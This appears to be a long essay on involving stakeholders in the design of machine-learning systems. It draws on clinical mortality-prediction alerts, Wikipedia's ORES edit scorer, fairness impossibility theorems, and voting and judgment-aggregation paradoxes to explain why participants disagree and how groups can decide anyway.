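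A later version, which appears to use the same model, is more selective. Schenone, Seevaratnam and colleagues describe it in *Development and Implementation of a Non-Interruptive Best Practice Alert Using Dual Algorithms*. The alert is for patients who are in the top quarter for risk of death and have more than a 20% chance of returning to hospital within 30 days. Between October 2022 and October 2024, 6,142 stays met both conditions. The hospital randomly showed the alert to staff in about two-thirds of these stays and hid it in the rest. Staff wrote more advance care planning notes when they could see the alert.

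Trials of similar systems elsewhere have had mixed results. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* reports a randomised trial with 20,506 cancer patients. Prompts to doctors raised the share of appointments with high-risk patients that included a serious illness conversation from 3.4% to 13.5%, and fewer patients received cancer drugs at the very end of life. But at another American university, an alert based on predicted mortality made no meaningful difference to end-of-life care. Its designers listed the alert's design and the model's poor performance among the possible reasons.

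### Is risk of death a good proxy for needing the conversation?

None of the five disagreements was directly about the training target, although it is an obvious one to question. Old records usually show who died but not who needed a conversation. Jung and colleagues say that death within a year is a surrogate for being "appropriate for ACP" (advance care planning), which is hard to define in code. Most developers in this field have made a similar choice. Vu, Steinmann and colleagues (2023), in *Applications of Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, found that 15 of 22 publications used machine learning to predict mortality.

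The proxy would fail for some patients. Someone with early dementia may live for years but should have the conversation soon, while they still can. Someone with a few months left may already have settled everything with their family.

Jung and colleagues compared the model with an experienced palliative care nurse, who read the records of newly admitted patients without seeing the model's output. The two agreed fairly well, but the nurse had to say whether it would be a surprise if the patient died within 12 months. That question is also about death, so the agreement doesn't show much about who needs to talk. Lu and colleagues add that clinicians answer it unreliably. In 16 earlier studies, clinicians identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who went on to die.

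*Looking Beyond Mortality Prediction* reports a more useful test of a different tool at four primary care practices in Boston. Twenty doctors judged which of their patients needed a conversation about serious illness, without knowing which ones the tool had flagged as likely to die.

| | Doctor saw a need | Doctor saw no need |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flagged the patient | 123 | 22 |
| Tool did not flag the patient | 56 | 83 |

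The doctors saw a need for a conversation in 85% of the flagged patients, but also in 40% of the others. A flag is therefore a good reason to start a conversation, but its absence doesn't show that a patient doesn't need one. The researchers had picked similar numbers of high-risk and low-risk patients. Low-risk patients are probably more common in an ordinary practice, in which case the tool would miss a larger share of those who need to talk than it did in the study. Only 20 of the 66 doctors invited took part, and nobody asked the patients whether they wanted the conversation.

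Vu and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less here than elsewhere in medicine, because a patient who gets palliative care too early can still have every other treatment. This is true as long as staff use the flag only to start a conversation. In *The PALLI-AI Framework*, Mora-Delgado, Rivas Jiménez and Lojo-Cruz (2026) warn of a "self-fulfilling prognosis", in which doctors hold back treatment from a patient they expect to die and so make the prediction come true. The radio programme's presenter imagined a care team quietly offering less to a Black woman whom the model had flagged. Yolonda Wilson, an ethicist, replied that the prediction could give cover to biases that staff already have. These risks are a good reason for the design team to spell out what the predictions are for.

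Mora-Delgado and colleagues want developers to state that survival is not the only proxy for need. But a better proxy is hard to find. They point out that records of who received palliative care mostly show who managed to reach the service, so a model trained on them would overlook the people who never did.

### Wikipedia's system for scoring edits

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so volunteers check new edits for vandalism and mistakes. From 2015, a machine learning service called ORES helped them by estimating how likely each edit was to be damaging. For *Keeping Community in the Loop*, Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020) interviewed 16 people about ORES. Five worked, or had worked, on ORES or for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The others were seven editors, two volunteer developers and two outside researchers.

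Smith and colleagues identified five shared values: ORES should reduce the work of maintaining the encyclopedia, leave final decisions to people, support different ways of working, encourage a wide range of editors to participate, and help the community know which people and algorithms it can trust. The researchers expected different groups to stress different values and were surprised to find no obvious conflict between the groups, but the values themselves often conflicted.

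Removing bad edits within seconds saves work, but it can drive away a newcomer who meant well. One developer suggested dealing with well-meant edits later, since a formatting error could stay up for an hour, or even a day, without doing much harm. Aaron Halfaker, the creator of ORES, had faced a similar conflict when he chose what information the model could use. He left out warnings an editor had received, which he called "rap sheets", because he thought it unfair to judge an edit by them. Leaving them out made the model less accurate, and he estimated that it almost doubled the number of edits reviewers had to read.

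Some of the faults were in tools people had built on ORES. A developer made a bot for Spanish Wikipedia that removed every edit ORES rated more likely than not to be vandalism. At that setting, three out of four removals were mistakes, and the bot ran for weeks because the community had no way to turn it off. The same error rate might have been acceptable in a tool that only gave editors a list to check, and editors said they would rather such a list be too long than too short. For a bot, Halfaker recommended setting a minimum share of removals that must be correct, then catching as much vandalism as possible within that limit.

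Other faults were unrelated to the model's accuracy. Huggle, a popular tool for reviewing edits, let people undo an edit but had no button for improving it. Reviewers therefore often undid edits that needed only a small correction, which worked against their goal of better articles.

Smith and colleagues made 25 recommendations for the model, the interface and the work process. Communities could choose a version of the model according to which errors they most want to avoid, such as wrongly flagging newcomers. Editors should be able to see when an algorithm has undone their work and how to contest it. After reviewers mark an edit as bad, another tool could check whether it came from a well-meaning newcomer, so that someone can help them.

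The Wikimedia Foundation has since replaced ORES with Lift Wing, a service for running its models. It also has newer models that predict whether other editors will revert an edit. Reverts are easy to record, but if reviewers are too quick to revert newcomers, a model trained on reverts will learn to flag newcomers too.

The groups may have agreed partly because of who took part. Smith and colleagues found it hard to recruit newcomers, and they presumably could not interview people who had left after their first edits were undone. Halfaker also co-wrote the study and helped to find participants, although he did not analyse the interviews. The researchers posted a draft on a Wikipedia discussion page, where editors confirmed the five values, but regular editors are the most likely to read that page.

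### A fault that only an audit could find

An American care-management algorithm used past spending as a proxy for health need. By auditing the records, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found that it underestimated how much help Black patients needed, because less had been spent on their care. Interviews would probably not have exposed this, the algorithm's main fault. According to figures cited by Mora-Delgado and colleagues, correcting it would raise the share of Black patients among those flagged for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

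No patient could have noticed this, because patients know how ill they are but don't know their own score or the scores and illnesses of other patients. A doctor might suspect that something was wrong but would see too few patients to be sure.

Lu and colleagues audited the Stanford model and found that it was more likely to miss high-risk patients among Hispanic or Latino men whose race was recorded as "Other", a fault the interviews had not revealed. Stanford Medicine, however, says the model predicts survival without the unconscious bias that may affect human judgement. The audit's main calculation needed only 66 general medicine patients, so the finding for such a small subgroup is uncertain. The audit took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months, and poor data on patients' race and ethnicity made it harder.

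Audits also miss problems that don't show up in an error rate, such as Huggle's missing button or a patient's distress at how a doctor broke the news. An auditor needs a second measure to compare with the first. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that cost was a bad proxy for illness because they had separate information about illness and thought to use it. Vindell Washington, who runs a health technology company, said on the radio programme that developers often report no evidence of a problem before they have looked for one. Participants can tell auditors where to look. For example, a patient who has put off seeing a doctor because of the price knows that low spending doesn't mean good health.

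### How reliable is participants' criticism?

People can misunderstand the system they criticise. On Point told listeners that Stanford's model was a deep neural network that took account of race and doctors' notes. Lu and colleagues describe a different kind of model, which used age, sex and orders for tests and procedures, and state that race was not an input. A listener who objected to the use of race would have been wrong about the model, but the worry was reasonable, because a model can serve some groups worse without any information about race, as the cost algorithm did.

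Participants' accounts of what happened to them therefore deserve more trust than their explanations of why it happened. One Wikipedia editor said he didn't need to know how a BMW works to drive it. He also thought that only editors with a record of good edits should give feedback on ORES. That rule would keep out careless complaints, but it would also exclude the newcomers whose work ORES was most likely to flag.

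Participants may also be defending the way they already work. The encyclopedia's editors preferred a style close to their own to a chatty chatbot. Li and colleagues wanted their workflow to weaken a hierarchy in which doctors made the decisions. So a doctor who objected to therapists seeing the flag could have been protecting either patients or the doctor's own authority. It is hard to know which, but the hospital can ask what harm the doctor expects and then check whether it happens.

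It can also compare the new system with what staff did before, as Cohen recommends for any ethical objection to medical AI. In the Stanford cancer clinics that later tried a similar model, only 3% of patients had any advance care planning on record from a visit beforehand, so the old practice was a poor alternative. But professionals often have reasons that are not in any record. One of the Boston doctors thought the conversation would be too emotionally hard for a patient the tool had flagged.

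A harder problem is that people judge only what they can see. Doctors notice when a tool flags a patient needlessly but not when it fails to flag someone it should have, and patients may never learn that a model has assessed them. Organisers can get around this by choosing which cases people look at. The Boston doctors saw flagged and unflagged patients in random order, which is how they identified 56 people the tool had missed. Wikipedia could show editors a similar mix of flagged and unflagged edits, hide the model's scores, and ask some newcomers to judge the edits too.

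## Why do participants disagree?

Suppose a hospital asks a panel whether to use a model that flags patients who may have a serious disease, and two members disagree. They might mean different things by a word such as "fair", or hold different beliefs about how well the model works. They might agree on both but differ in how much they care about privacy. They may have different interests and duties, as a doctor and a finance director do. Or each member's views may be consistent, and the problem may come from how the panel combines them.

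A panel that misjudges why its members disagree can waste a lot of time. For example, more data can settle a disagreement about how often the model is wrong, but not one about how bad a wrong flag is. Disputes often have several causes, and few studies of participation try to separate them.

### Different meanings for one word

Panel members who all want a model to be fair may mean different things by "fair". The panel can check by showing them the same results and asking each of them whether the model is fair.

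Suppose the hospital tries the model on two groups of 100 patients. In both groups, it catches 80% of the ill patients and wrongly flags 20% of the healthy ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 50 | 20 |
| Healthy patients | 50 | 80 |
| Ill patients flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are right | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

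One member calls this fair, because an ill patient has the same chance of getting help in either group and a healthy patient has the same chance of a false alarm. Another calls it unfair, because a flag in group B is right only half the time, so flagged patients in that group more often go through frightening tests they don't need. The two members disagree about what "fair" means, even though they accept all the same numbers in the table.

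A better choice of threshold won't satisfy both of them. Chouldechova's equation, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), shows why:

false alarm rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) / *r* × *c*

Here *p* is the share of the group that is ill, *r* is the share of flags that are right, and *c* is the share of ill patients the model catches. Suppose the developers want flags in group B to be right 80% of the time, as they are in group A, and want the model to still catch 80% of ill patients. The false alarm rate in group B would have to fall to 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. Healthy patients in group A would then be four times as likely as those in group B to get a false alarm. The groups can have the same false alarm rate, the same share of right flags and the same share of ill patients caught only if both groups have the same share of ill patients or the model makes no mistakes.

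*The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) adds another measure, the number of flags for each person who is actually ill. In the example, it is 1.0 in group A and 1.6 in group B. When the groups differ in how many people are ill, equalising any one of the three measures makes the other two unequal, unless the predictor is perfect or trivial.

One such dispute was over the fairness of COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind it, defended it on the grounds that its predictions were equally reliable for Black and White defendants, while critics objected to its unequal error rates. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, and given that difference, equally reliable predictions guaranteed unequal error rates. Philosophers haven't settled the matter either. *Fairness in machine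 learning* (2020) argues against using equal false alarm rates as a measure of fairness.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that the right measure depends on the use. If a flag leads only to a second look, missing the same share of ill people in each group may matter most. If it leads to detention, false alarms matter more, because each one means detaining somebody who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one threshold to everybody needs a score that means the same thing for every patient. The advice is sensible, but the panel's members could still disagree about whether a flag for a serious disease leads only to a second look.

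In *EARN Fairness* (2024), Luo, Nakao and colleagues asked 18 people with no background in AI to choose among eight measures of fairness for software that rates people's credit. Each participant worked alone with an interactive tool that explained the measures, then ranked their top three. Seven gave first place to conditional statistical parity, which compares groups only among people with similar jobs, savings or credit history. Six chose counterfactual fairness, under which a person's rating would stay the same if, say, their sex were different. Five chose consistency, which means that similar people get similar ratings. Two participants had a tie for first place. Nobody's first choice was the measure most common in AI research, which compares the share of each group that gets a good rating. Participants also differed in the largest gap between groups they would accept, from 0% to 30%.

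The participants had all seen the same explanations and data, so their disagreement is fairly good evidence that people hold different ideas of fairness. Some of the disagreement may come from confusion, though, since eight participants found the tool mentally demanding.

Participants may also disagree because they define the same word differently. *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses* (Victor and Bélisle-Pipon, 2024) reviews 115 papers on medical AI, finds 44 conflicts between values, and treats disputes over definitions as a separate category. For example, one group may define health as the absence of disease, and another as the ability to pursue one's vital goals. A person who wants privacy from a care robot might mean that it should stay out of the bedroom, or that it shouldn't save its camera footage.

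Professionals who build these systems also disagree about what a value means, as VALIDATE's staff did about "validity". For *It is currently hodgepodge*, Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 people at ten organisations, including engineers, designers, managers and policy advisers. Colleagues defined values such as equity differently and then tied them to different features of the data, such as skin tone. One researcher who studied users wanted to interpret a language model's behaviour well enough to diagnose its faults, while the users wanted a simple account they could follow, and "explainable" in a value statement could mean either.

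Sometimes people interpret a value differently and nobody notices. *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML* (Mothilal, Guha and Ahmed, 2024) draws on accounts from 22 data scientists, engineers and other technical staff of how they put values into practice. They often decided privately what a value meant and didn't write it down. One gave the example of a company that lists inclusivity as a value. A developer might add Spanish or Hindi, which suits the business, but the less widely spoken half of the world's languages would still be missing. The managers who listed the value might never learn that a developer had decided what it meant.

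### Different beliefs about facts

People who disagree about a fact should be able to say what evidence would change their minds. If they get that evidence and still disagree, their dispute was at least partly about something other than that fact.

One of Varanasi and Goyal's interviewees had worked on a model to automate street lighting for a client. The team wanted to prioritise areas with high crime rates, because blackouts there would be dangerous. The client replied that people in those areas would vandalise the lights again and repairs would pile up. Varanasi and Goyal present this as a conflict between safety and efficiency, which it partly is. But how long a repaired light lasts in a high-crime area is a question of fact, and the client could have checked by repairing a few. If the lights had lasted and the client had still refused, it would have been clear that the client cared less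 about safety than cost. Instead, the request went into a backlog, and the team stopped pursuing it.

Facts can also decide whether a fairness complaint is justified. An engineer in the same study oversaw a model that made health recommendations. Some ethnic groups are more prone to certain conditions, so a model that flags them more often may be correct, even if it looks biased to someone who doesn't know this. Similarly, the hospital panel can't tell from its table whether 50 patients in group A really are ill, or whether doctors have overdiagnosed group A and missed cases in group B. If the records are wrong, so are all the percentages, and arguing about which of them should be equal won't help. The panel would need a separate measure of illness, like the one that exposed the American care-management algorithm.

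Participants can disagree about how people will react. Another team tried to be transparent by adding many explanations of how its model reached its results, but user feedback showed that so many explanations led people to trust the feature more than they should. Before that feedback, two people who valued transparency equally could have disagreed about adding the explanations only because they predicted different effects on users.

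### Different weights on shared values

Victor and Bélisle-Pipon found a conflict between accuracy and transparency in 16 of the 115 papers, more than any other conflict. Part of it is factual, because developers can build a simple model and a complex one for the same task and compare them. When the complex one is more accurate, people who value both qualities have to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon imagine a radiologist who wants to check the software's reasoning and a patient who mainly wants the right diagnosis, though they admit this may oversimplify what patients want.

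Such conflicts can arise within one person. The review also describes navigation software for people with dementia. If it lets them choose their own way, they may get lost or walk into traffic, but if it guides them step by step, they lose some of their independence. Almost anyone would want both safety and independence, so a single user could be torn between them.

The review describes conflicts that scholars wrote about. It is a good guide to the trade-offs medical AI can raise, but it doesn't show how often participants disagree about them.

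To see whether members disagree because they weigh errors differently, a panel has to hold the facts and the definitions constant. Suppose two members accept that a patient has a 20% chance of being ill, but only one wants further tests. By the threshold formula *F* / (*F* + *M*) from the child protection example, that member must think a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, and the other must think it is less than four times as bad. But if one had put the chance at 30% and the other at 10%, they could have weighed the errors identically and still disagreed about the tests. The panel can distinguish these two kinds of dispute by asking each member to estimate the risk and, separately, to give the risk at which they would act.

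The English citizens' juries kept other causes of disagreement nearly constant, because all the jurors compared the same imaginary systems with the same stated accuracy. Jurors still disagreed about hiring. Much of that disagreement probably arose because they gave different weights to accuracy and explanations, although they may also have had different beliefs about whether a rejected applicant can use an explanation.

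Mothilal and colleagues' interviews contain a similar contrast. A team leader in public health would deploy a model that worked significantly worse for women than for men, as long as it improved on current practice for both. A researcher in health AI worried about a model that improves life for one group and changes nothing for another, because it "still creates two tiers in the system". They were discussing different models, but neither doubted that some people would gain. They differed over how much the inequality should count against that gain.

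### Values that may have no common scale

Philosophers call values incommensurable when they "lack a common measure" (Chang 2013, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*). If accuracy and privacy are incommensurable, participants can't choose between them by weighing both on a single scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" only for abstract values. It calls two concrete options incomparable when no statement of how they compare, such as "this one is better", is true.

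Options can be comparable even when the values behind them are incommensurable. People can often rank options without being able to say how much better one is. Nobody has a unit for measuring both accuracy and explanation, yet every English juror chose a system for diagnosing strokes.

Some people refuse to trade one value for another. The philosopher James Griffin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, says that one value trumps another if any amount of it is worth more than any amount of the other. A panel member who would never allow the use of patients' records without consent, however many lives it saved, treats consent this way. Griffin also describes a weaker pattern, in which one value takes priority only once there is enough of the other. A member might care only about accuracy until the model is as good as a doctor, and after that prefer any improvement in its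 explanations to any further gain in accuracy. An organiser can look for both patterns by increasing the offered gain and noting whether the person ever changes their choice.

A member may also be unable to say whether an accurate model without explanations is better or worse than a less accurate one with them. If the two were exactly equal, the slightest improvement to one, perhaps one more correct diagnosis in 100,000, should make it better, but the member would probably still be undecided. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, uses this kind of argument to show that two options, such as a career in accounting and one in skydiving, can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. Chang calls such options "on a par".

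Not every philosopher accepts this. A simpler explanation of some cases is that the member doesn't yet know enough about the two models. But if Chang is right, two panel members could choose differently without either being mistaken, and studying the models further wouldn't show which member to follow.

### Different interests and duties

Participants may disagree because their jobs place different demands on them. A doctor has a duty to the patient, a manager has a budget, and a developer has a deadline. But people in different jobs also know different things, which could explain their disagreement too. Changing someone's role and seeing whether their view changes would help separate the two explanations. Several students who used the Value Cards said that playing a role other than their own had made them more stubborn, which hints that the role itself has an effect.

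Differences in role can't fully explain why participants disagree. All 18 people in the credit study took part as members of the public whom such software might judge, and they still disagreed. Some of their reasons concerned personal interest. One participant, who had a management job, cared more about comparisons with other managers. Another thought it would be selfish to choose a measure based on individuals, because measures based on groups do more for fairness in society as a whole.

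In companies, a single employee often has to handle the conflict between competing interests. Nearly all of the ten practitioners whom Kallina and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as mediators between their company's commercial interests and the people outside it. None had worked out a system's objectives together with its intended users or others it would affect. Kallina and colleagues think their interviewees were unusually sympathetic to outsiders, so the typical practitioner may push less hard for outsiders' interests.

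A data scientist at a consultancy was blunt about incentives, telling Mothilal and colleagues that "unless fairness comes as a requirement, we don't do it". Seventeen of the 22 participants said their bosses weren't available to hear about technical choices that could affect fairness. Another participant had tried to explain an assumption that might change some of a model's predictions, but non-technical colleagues weren't interested as long as the model performed well.

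People who support the same value can still disagree because their interests differ. A research director in Varanasi and Goyal's study was helping teams make their models explainable but worried that explainable AI is "largely an exercise in persuasion". The company wanted customers to trust and buy its software, whereas the director wanted the software to deserve that trust. Both would support a value statement in favor of explanations, but they would disagree when an honest explanation made the product look bad.

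Interests are hard to identify because people seldom argue from them openly. The street-lighting client who talked about vandalism may have sincerely expected it, or may have predicted it because that helped their case. A radiologist who asks for an explanation could be protecting the patient, avoiding a lawsuit, or both. The panel can't be sure of people's motives, but it can ask who would be worse off under each option, and whether participants would still support their own proposals if they were the ones worse off.

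### When the counting causes the trouble

Suppose three members of the hospital panel agree on the facts and on what the words mean. Each ranks three values by which should take priority when the values conflict.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Accuracy | Explainability | Privacy |
| Member 2 | Explainability | Privacy | Accuracy |
| Member 3 | Privacy | Accuracy | Explainability |

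Members 1 and 3 put accuracy above explainability, so accuracy wins by two votes to one. Explainability beats privacy by two to one because members 1 and 2 prefer it. Yet privacy beats accuracy, also by two to one, because members 2 and 3 prefer privacy. Each value loses to another, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

The order of voting then decides the result. If the panel first votes between accuracy and explainability, then between the winner and privacy, privacy wins. If it starts with explainability and privacy, accuracy wins, and if it starts with accuracy and privacy, explainability wins. A facilitator who sets the agenda therefore chooses the panel's top value, perhaps without realising it.

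A panel can also contradict itself on yes-or-no questions. Suppose every member agrees that the hospital should use the model only if it is accurate enough and does not also need to come with an explanation.

| | Accurate enough? | Accuracy suffices? | Use the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

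Each member is consistent, but the majority's views are not, because most members think the model meets each condition and most also think the hospital shouldn't use it. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a more extreme case. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each thinks a different condition isn't met, so all three reject the idea, even though a majority accepts each condition.

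To find out whether the counting is at fault, organisers need each member's answers, not just the totals. They can then check whether individuals were consistent and whether another way of counting would change the outcome. In the English juries' vote on criminal justice, for example, the fully explained system won with 15 votes, ahead of 13 for the partly explained one and eight for the one with no explanation. If those last eight jurors had made the partly explained system their second choice because it was more accurate, it would have beaten the winner by 21 votes to 15, but the totals don't include second choices.

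Luo and colleagues published each participant's top three fairness measures, so anyone can recount them. Conditional statistical parity has the most first choices. It also beats every other measure head to head if we rank the measures each participant left out below the ones they listed, so the counting method didn't cause the disagreement over first place. The counting method does affect the order of the runners-up. Counterfactual fairness has six first choices and consistency has five, but consistency leads by 23 points to 21 if a first place earns three points, a second two and a third one.

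### What the theorems prove

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method of combining rankings avoids this kind of trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions that a good method might have to meet:

- It works whatever rankings the members happen to hold.
- It always produces a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
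- If every member prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too.
- There is no member whose preferences the group's ranking must always follow, whatever the others want.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow proved that when two or more people rank more than two options, no method can meet all five conditions. Majority votes on each pair fail because they can produce a cycle. Awarding points by rank avoids the cycle but breaks the last condition. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the panel's three values tie at three points each. If member 2 then moves privacy from second place to last, accuracy gets four points and explainability still has three. Accuracy now ranks above explainability, although no member has changed how they rank those two against each other.

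The theorem shows that no method can guarantee a good result for every possible set of rankings, not that groups usually end up in cycles. Some sets cause no difficulty. Duncan Black found that majority voting avoids cycles when the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from that person's favourite. The juries' three systems, which ran from full explanation to highest accuracy, probably come close to meeting this condition. Accuracy, explainability and privacy have no such natural order, and Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no single line fits all three rankings in a cycle like the panel's.

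Arrow's result also applies only to rankings, which don't record how strongly anyone feels. Arrow thought it made no sense to compare the strength of different people's preferences. The economist Amartya Sen replied that good collective decisions need more information than rankings contain. The political scientist William Riker took the theorem to prove that government by the will of the people is impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most specialists have moved beyond such negative readings and study which of the theorem's conditions are worth giving up. The problem doesn't arise with only two options, because majority rule then treats all voters equally and both options equally.

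List and Pettit proved a similar result for yes-or-no judgements. It applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two independent statements and also whether both are true. Suppose the group's method must accept any consistent set of answers from each member, treat all members alike, and decide every statement by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that statement. No such method can always give the group a complete and consistent set of answers that includes everything that follows from them. This rules out simple majorities, two-thirds majorities and many other rules.

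List and Pettit think the demand to treat all statements alike is the most open to challenge, and a panel may well regard some questions as more basic than others. Their result was the first of many like it. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) describes how later researchers reached the theorem that specialists now regard as the field's standard.

### Do groups agree until they get to the details?

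Someone could object that all this overstates how common disagreement is, because groups often agree about values and disagree mainly when they have to be specific.

Participants seem to agree more easily on general values than on specific decisions. The Australian jury's recommendations were mostly general and unanimous, and the two exceptions concerned specific questions, such as who exactly should have a right to AI in health care. Wikipedia's shared values conflicted once someone had to decide how quickly to remove a newcomer's edit.

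In Varanasi and Goyal's interviews, most tensions arose while colleagues were still working out what a value meant, and these tensions often led teams to drop the discussion. Earlier studies of established values such as privacy had found that tensions arose later, when people put a value into practice. At one non-profit institute, colleagues disagreed about whether to write a general statement of values at all. A data scientist there estimated that half of their colleagues believed in a single set of values for the whole organisation, while the other half were "vehemently opposed" and thought that values depend on the project.

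The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Choosing a measure of equity is already a specific decision, even if nobody has written any code. People have argued about privacy for decades and share some idea of what it requires, whereas "explainability" is new enough that a team has to define it first. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* also reports that the organisers of a workshop about distant futures, where nobody had to build anything, found it hard to make sure that participants with different technical backgrounds understood one another. So disagreement can begin as soon as people ask what a word means, but 23 interviews, nearly all with staff of American organisations, can't show how often it does.

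Being specific can also help people agree. The jurors were close to unanimous about one system for diagnosing strokes. The encyclopedia's editors couldn't describe the right tone in general, but they agreed at once that four particular answers had the wrong tone. An example can settle what a word means and leave less room for people to imagine different facts.

The objection also relies on groups that appear to agree, and some of them may just have stopped talking. Eighteen of Varanasi and Goyal's 23 interviewees were comfortable discussing privacy and security, which had established rules and dedicated staff, but teams often put less familiar values aside. When developers decide privately what "inclusivity" means, they don't argue about it, and a researcher who looked only at meetings would conclude that the team agreed.

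Even when a group really agrees, other groups may not reach the same conclusion. Participants in the credit study ranked the fairness measures alone, then met in three teams. Luo and colleagues had put people with similar preferences in different teams. All three teams reached unanimous agreement by combining measures. One team, which had split three to three, decided to compare groups of similar applicants and to use counterfactual fairness only as a second check when someone complained. In another, nobody changed their mind after hearing everyone's reasons, and the members compromised only after a vote had also failed. The third team, which had the same information and task, put counterfactual fairness first.

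## What can a group do when it cannot agree?

The members of the hospital panel may agree on how often the model is wrong and on what "fair" means, but still want different thresholds for flagging a patient. They can keep talking, rank their values, vote, or require a set level of agreement. They can also agree on what to do without agreeing on why, record the dissent, give different users different settings, or decide not to build the software.

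### Talking longer, or ranking the values

More discussion helps most when members disagree about facts or the meaning of words. It can also work on questions of value, if people have the time. In the early 2000s, critics of the American system for allocating kidneys asked whether it was fair to older people and to different demographic groups. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that many rounds of public consultation, in a process that took 20 years, led to a new formula that weighs ten variables and was praised by both doctors and patient groups. Long consultations also favour groups with time and money, so the people who finally agree may just be those who were able to stay. Discussion may also change nobody's mind, as in the credit study, where the members of one team heard everybody's reasons and kept their original positions.

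A priority rule states which value wins when two of them conflict. It suits a conflict that recurs in the same form, because the panel can debate it once and the developers can apply the result many times. But a strict rule can force a bad choice. If accuracy always comes before explanation, the hospital must choose a model that is 91.0% accurate but gives no explanations over one that is 90.9% accurate and fully explains its results.

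### Voting on a number

Voting is quick and works when the options are clear and the losers will accept the result. But the minority may get nothing, however strongly its members feel, and majority votes on several linked questions can produce contradictory results.

A threshold is easier to vote on than a list of values, because numbers have an order. Suppose the five members of a panel want to flag patients whose risk is above 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 50% respectively. If each member prefers numbers closer to their own, the middle one, 15%, beats any other number in a head-to-head vote. The average is 22%, but if the panel used the average, the member who wants 50% could say 90% and pull it up to 30%, while the middle number would stay at 15%.

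The panel can also require more than a bare majority, as the Australian jury did when it asked for 24 votes out of 28. This protects minorities but lets a few people block a decision, so the panel should settle beforehand what happens if no option gets enough votes. Deadlock favours opponents of the model if the hospital can't use it without the panel's agreement, and supporters if the hospital can go ahead anyway.

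### Agreeing on what to do but not why

Suppose someone proposes that the hospital delete brain scans after two years. One member wants to protect privacy, another wants to save money on storage, and a third thinks old scans make the model less accurate. All three can support the proposal without settling which reason matters most. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement.

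The American commission that wrote the Belmont Report, a statement of principles for research on human subjects, often agreed about particular kinds of research without agreeing on the reasons. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who was on its staff, recalled that members found it much harder to agree on the principles behind their judgements.

This kind of agreement is fragile. If storage becomes almost free, the second member no longer has a reason to delete anything. Developers may also struggle to apply the rule to a case the panel didn't foresee, such as a scan with the patient's identity removed. The first member might be happy to keep it, but the third would still want it deleted. Writing each member's reason beside the rule at least helps developers see when they need to ask the panel again.

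### Deciding without agreement

A group can make a decision and record who disagreed. The record is most useful if it includes a prediction that someone can check. If a member objects that a 15% threshold will fill the clinic with healthy patients, the hospital can count them after six months and reopen the question. Until then the dissenter has to live with the decision, and the objection might never be read.

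Sometimes people who disagree can each have their own setting. One patient can get a long explanation of a result and another a short one, and Wikipedia's communities could each use a different version of the model that scores edits. This works when one person's choice makes little difference to anyone else. It can't settle who gets a kidney, because a kidney given to one patient can't go to another. Each extra setting also needs testing, and someone still has to choose the default, which many users will never change.

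The panel could also recommend not building the system, which makes sense when the people at risk can't accept any version of it and current practice is tolerable. But current practice also harms people, as the case of the unused cerebral palsy model showed.

### Anonymous rating and consensus thresholds

People may hold back because of who else is in the room, as VALIDATE's junior staff did in front of their leader. The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s to collect experts' forecasts, avoids this by having people rate items anonymously. The organisers might send each participant 40 possible requirements for a stroke tool and ask for a score from 1 (unimportant) to 9 (essential). They send everyone a summary of the scores, often with unsigned comments, and participants rate the items again. After two or three rounds, the organisers keep the items that reach a threshold.

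That threshold defines what counts as consensus, so the organisers should fix it before they see any scores. A health study outside machine learning counted an item as "in" if it met three conditions. At least 70% of participants had to score it 7 to 9, those high scorers had to include someone from every stakeholder group, and fewer than 15% of participants could score it 1 to 3. Here is how the rule works with 20 raters:

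| Scores of 7–9 | Scores of 4–6 | Scores of 1–3 | Every group among the high scorers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (70%) | 4 | 2 (10%) | Yes | In |
| 14 (70%) | 2 | 4 (20%) | Yes | Not in |
| 14 (70%) | 4 | 2 (10%) | No, patients are missing | Not in |
| 17 (85%) | 0 | 3 (15%) | Yes | Not in |

The result in the last row may look odd, since that item has more support than the one in the first row. Under the rule, three firm opponents out of 20 can block an item the other 17 consider essential, while an item with only 14 supporters gets in if most of the other six are lukewarm. Whether that is right depends on how much the organisers want to avoid imposing things on people who strongly object.

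The condition about stakeholder groups is weaker than it looks. If three of the 20 raters are patients, an item can pass when one of them scores it 8 and the other two score it 1. The organisers could instead require 70% support within each group, but any one of the three patients could then block any item, because two out of three is less than 70%.

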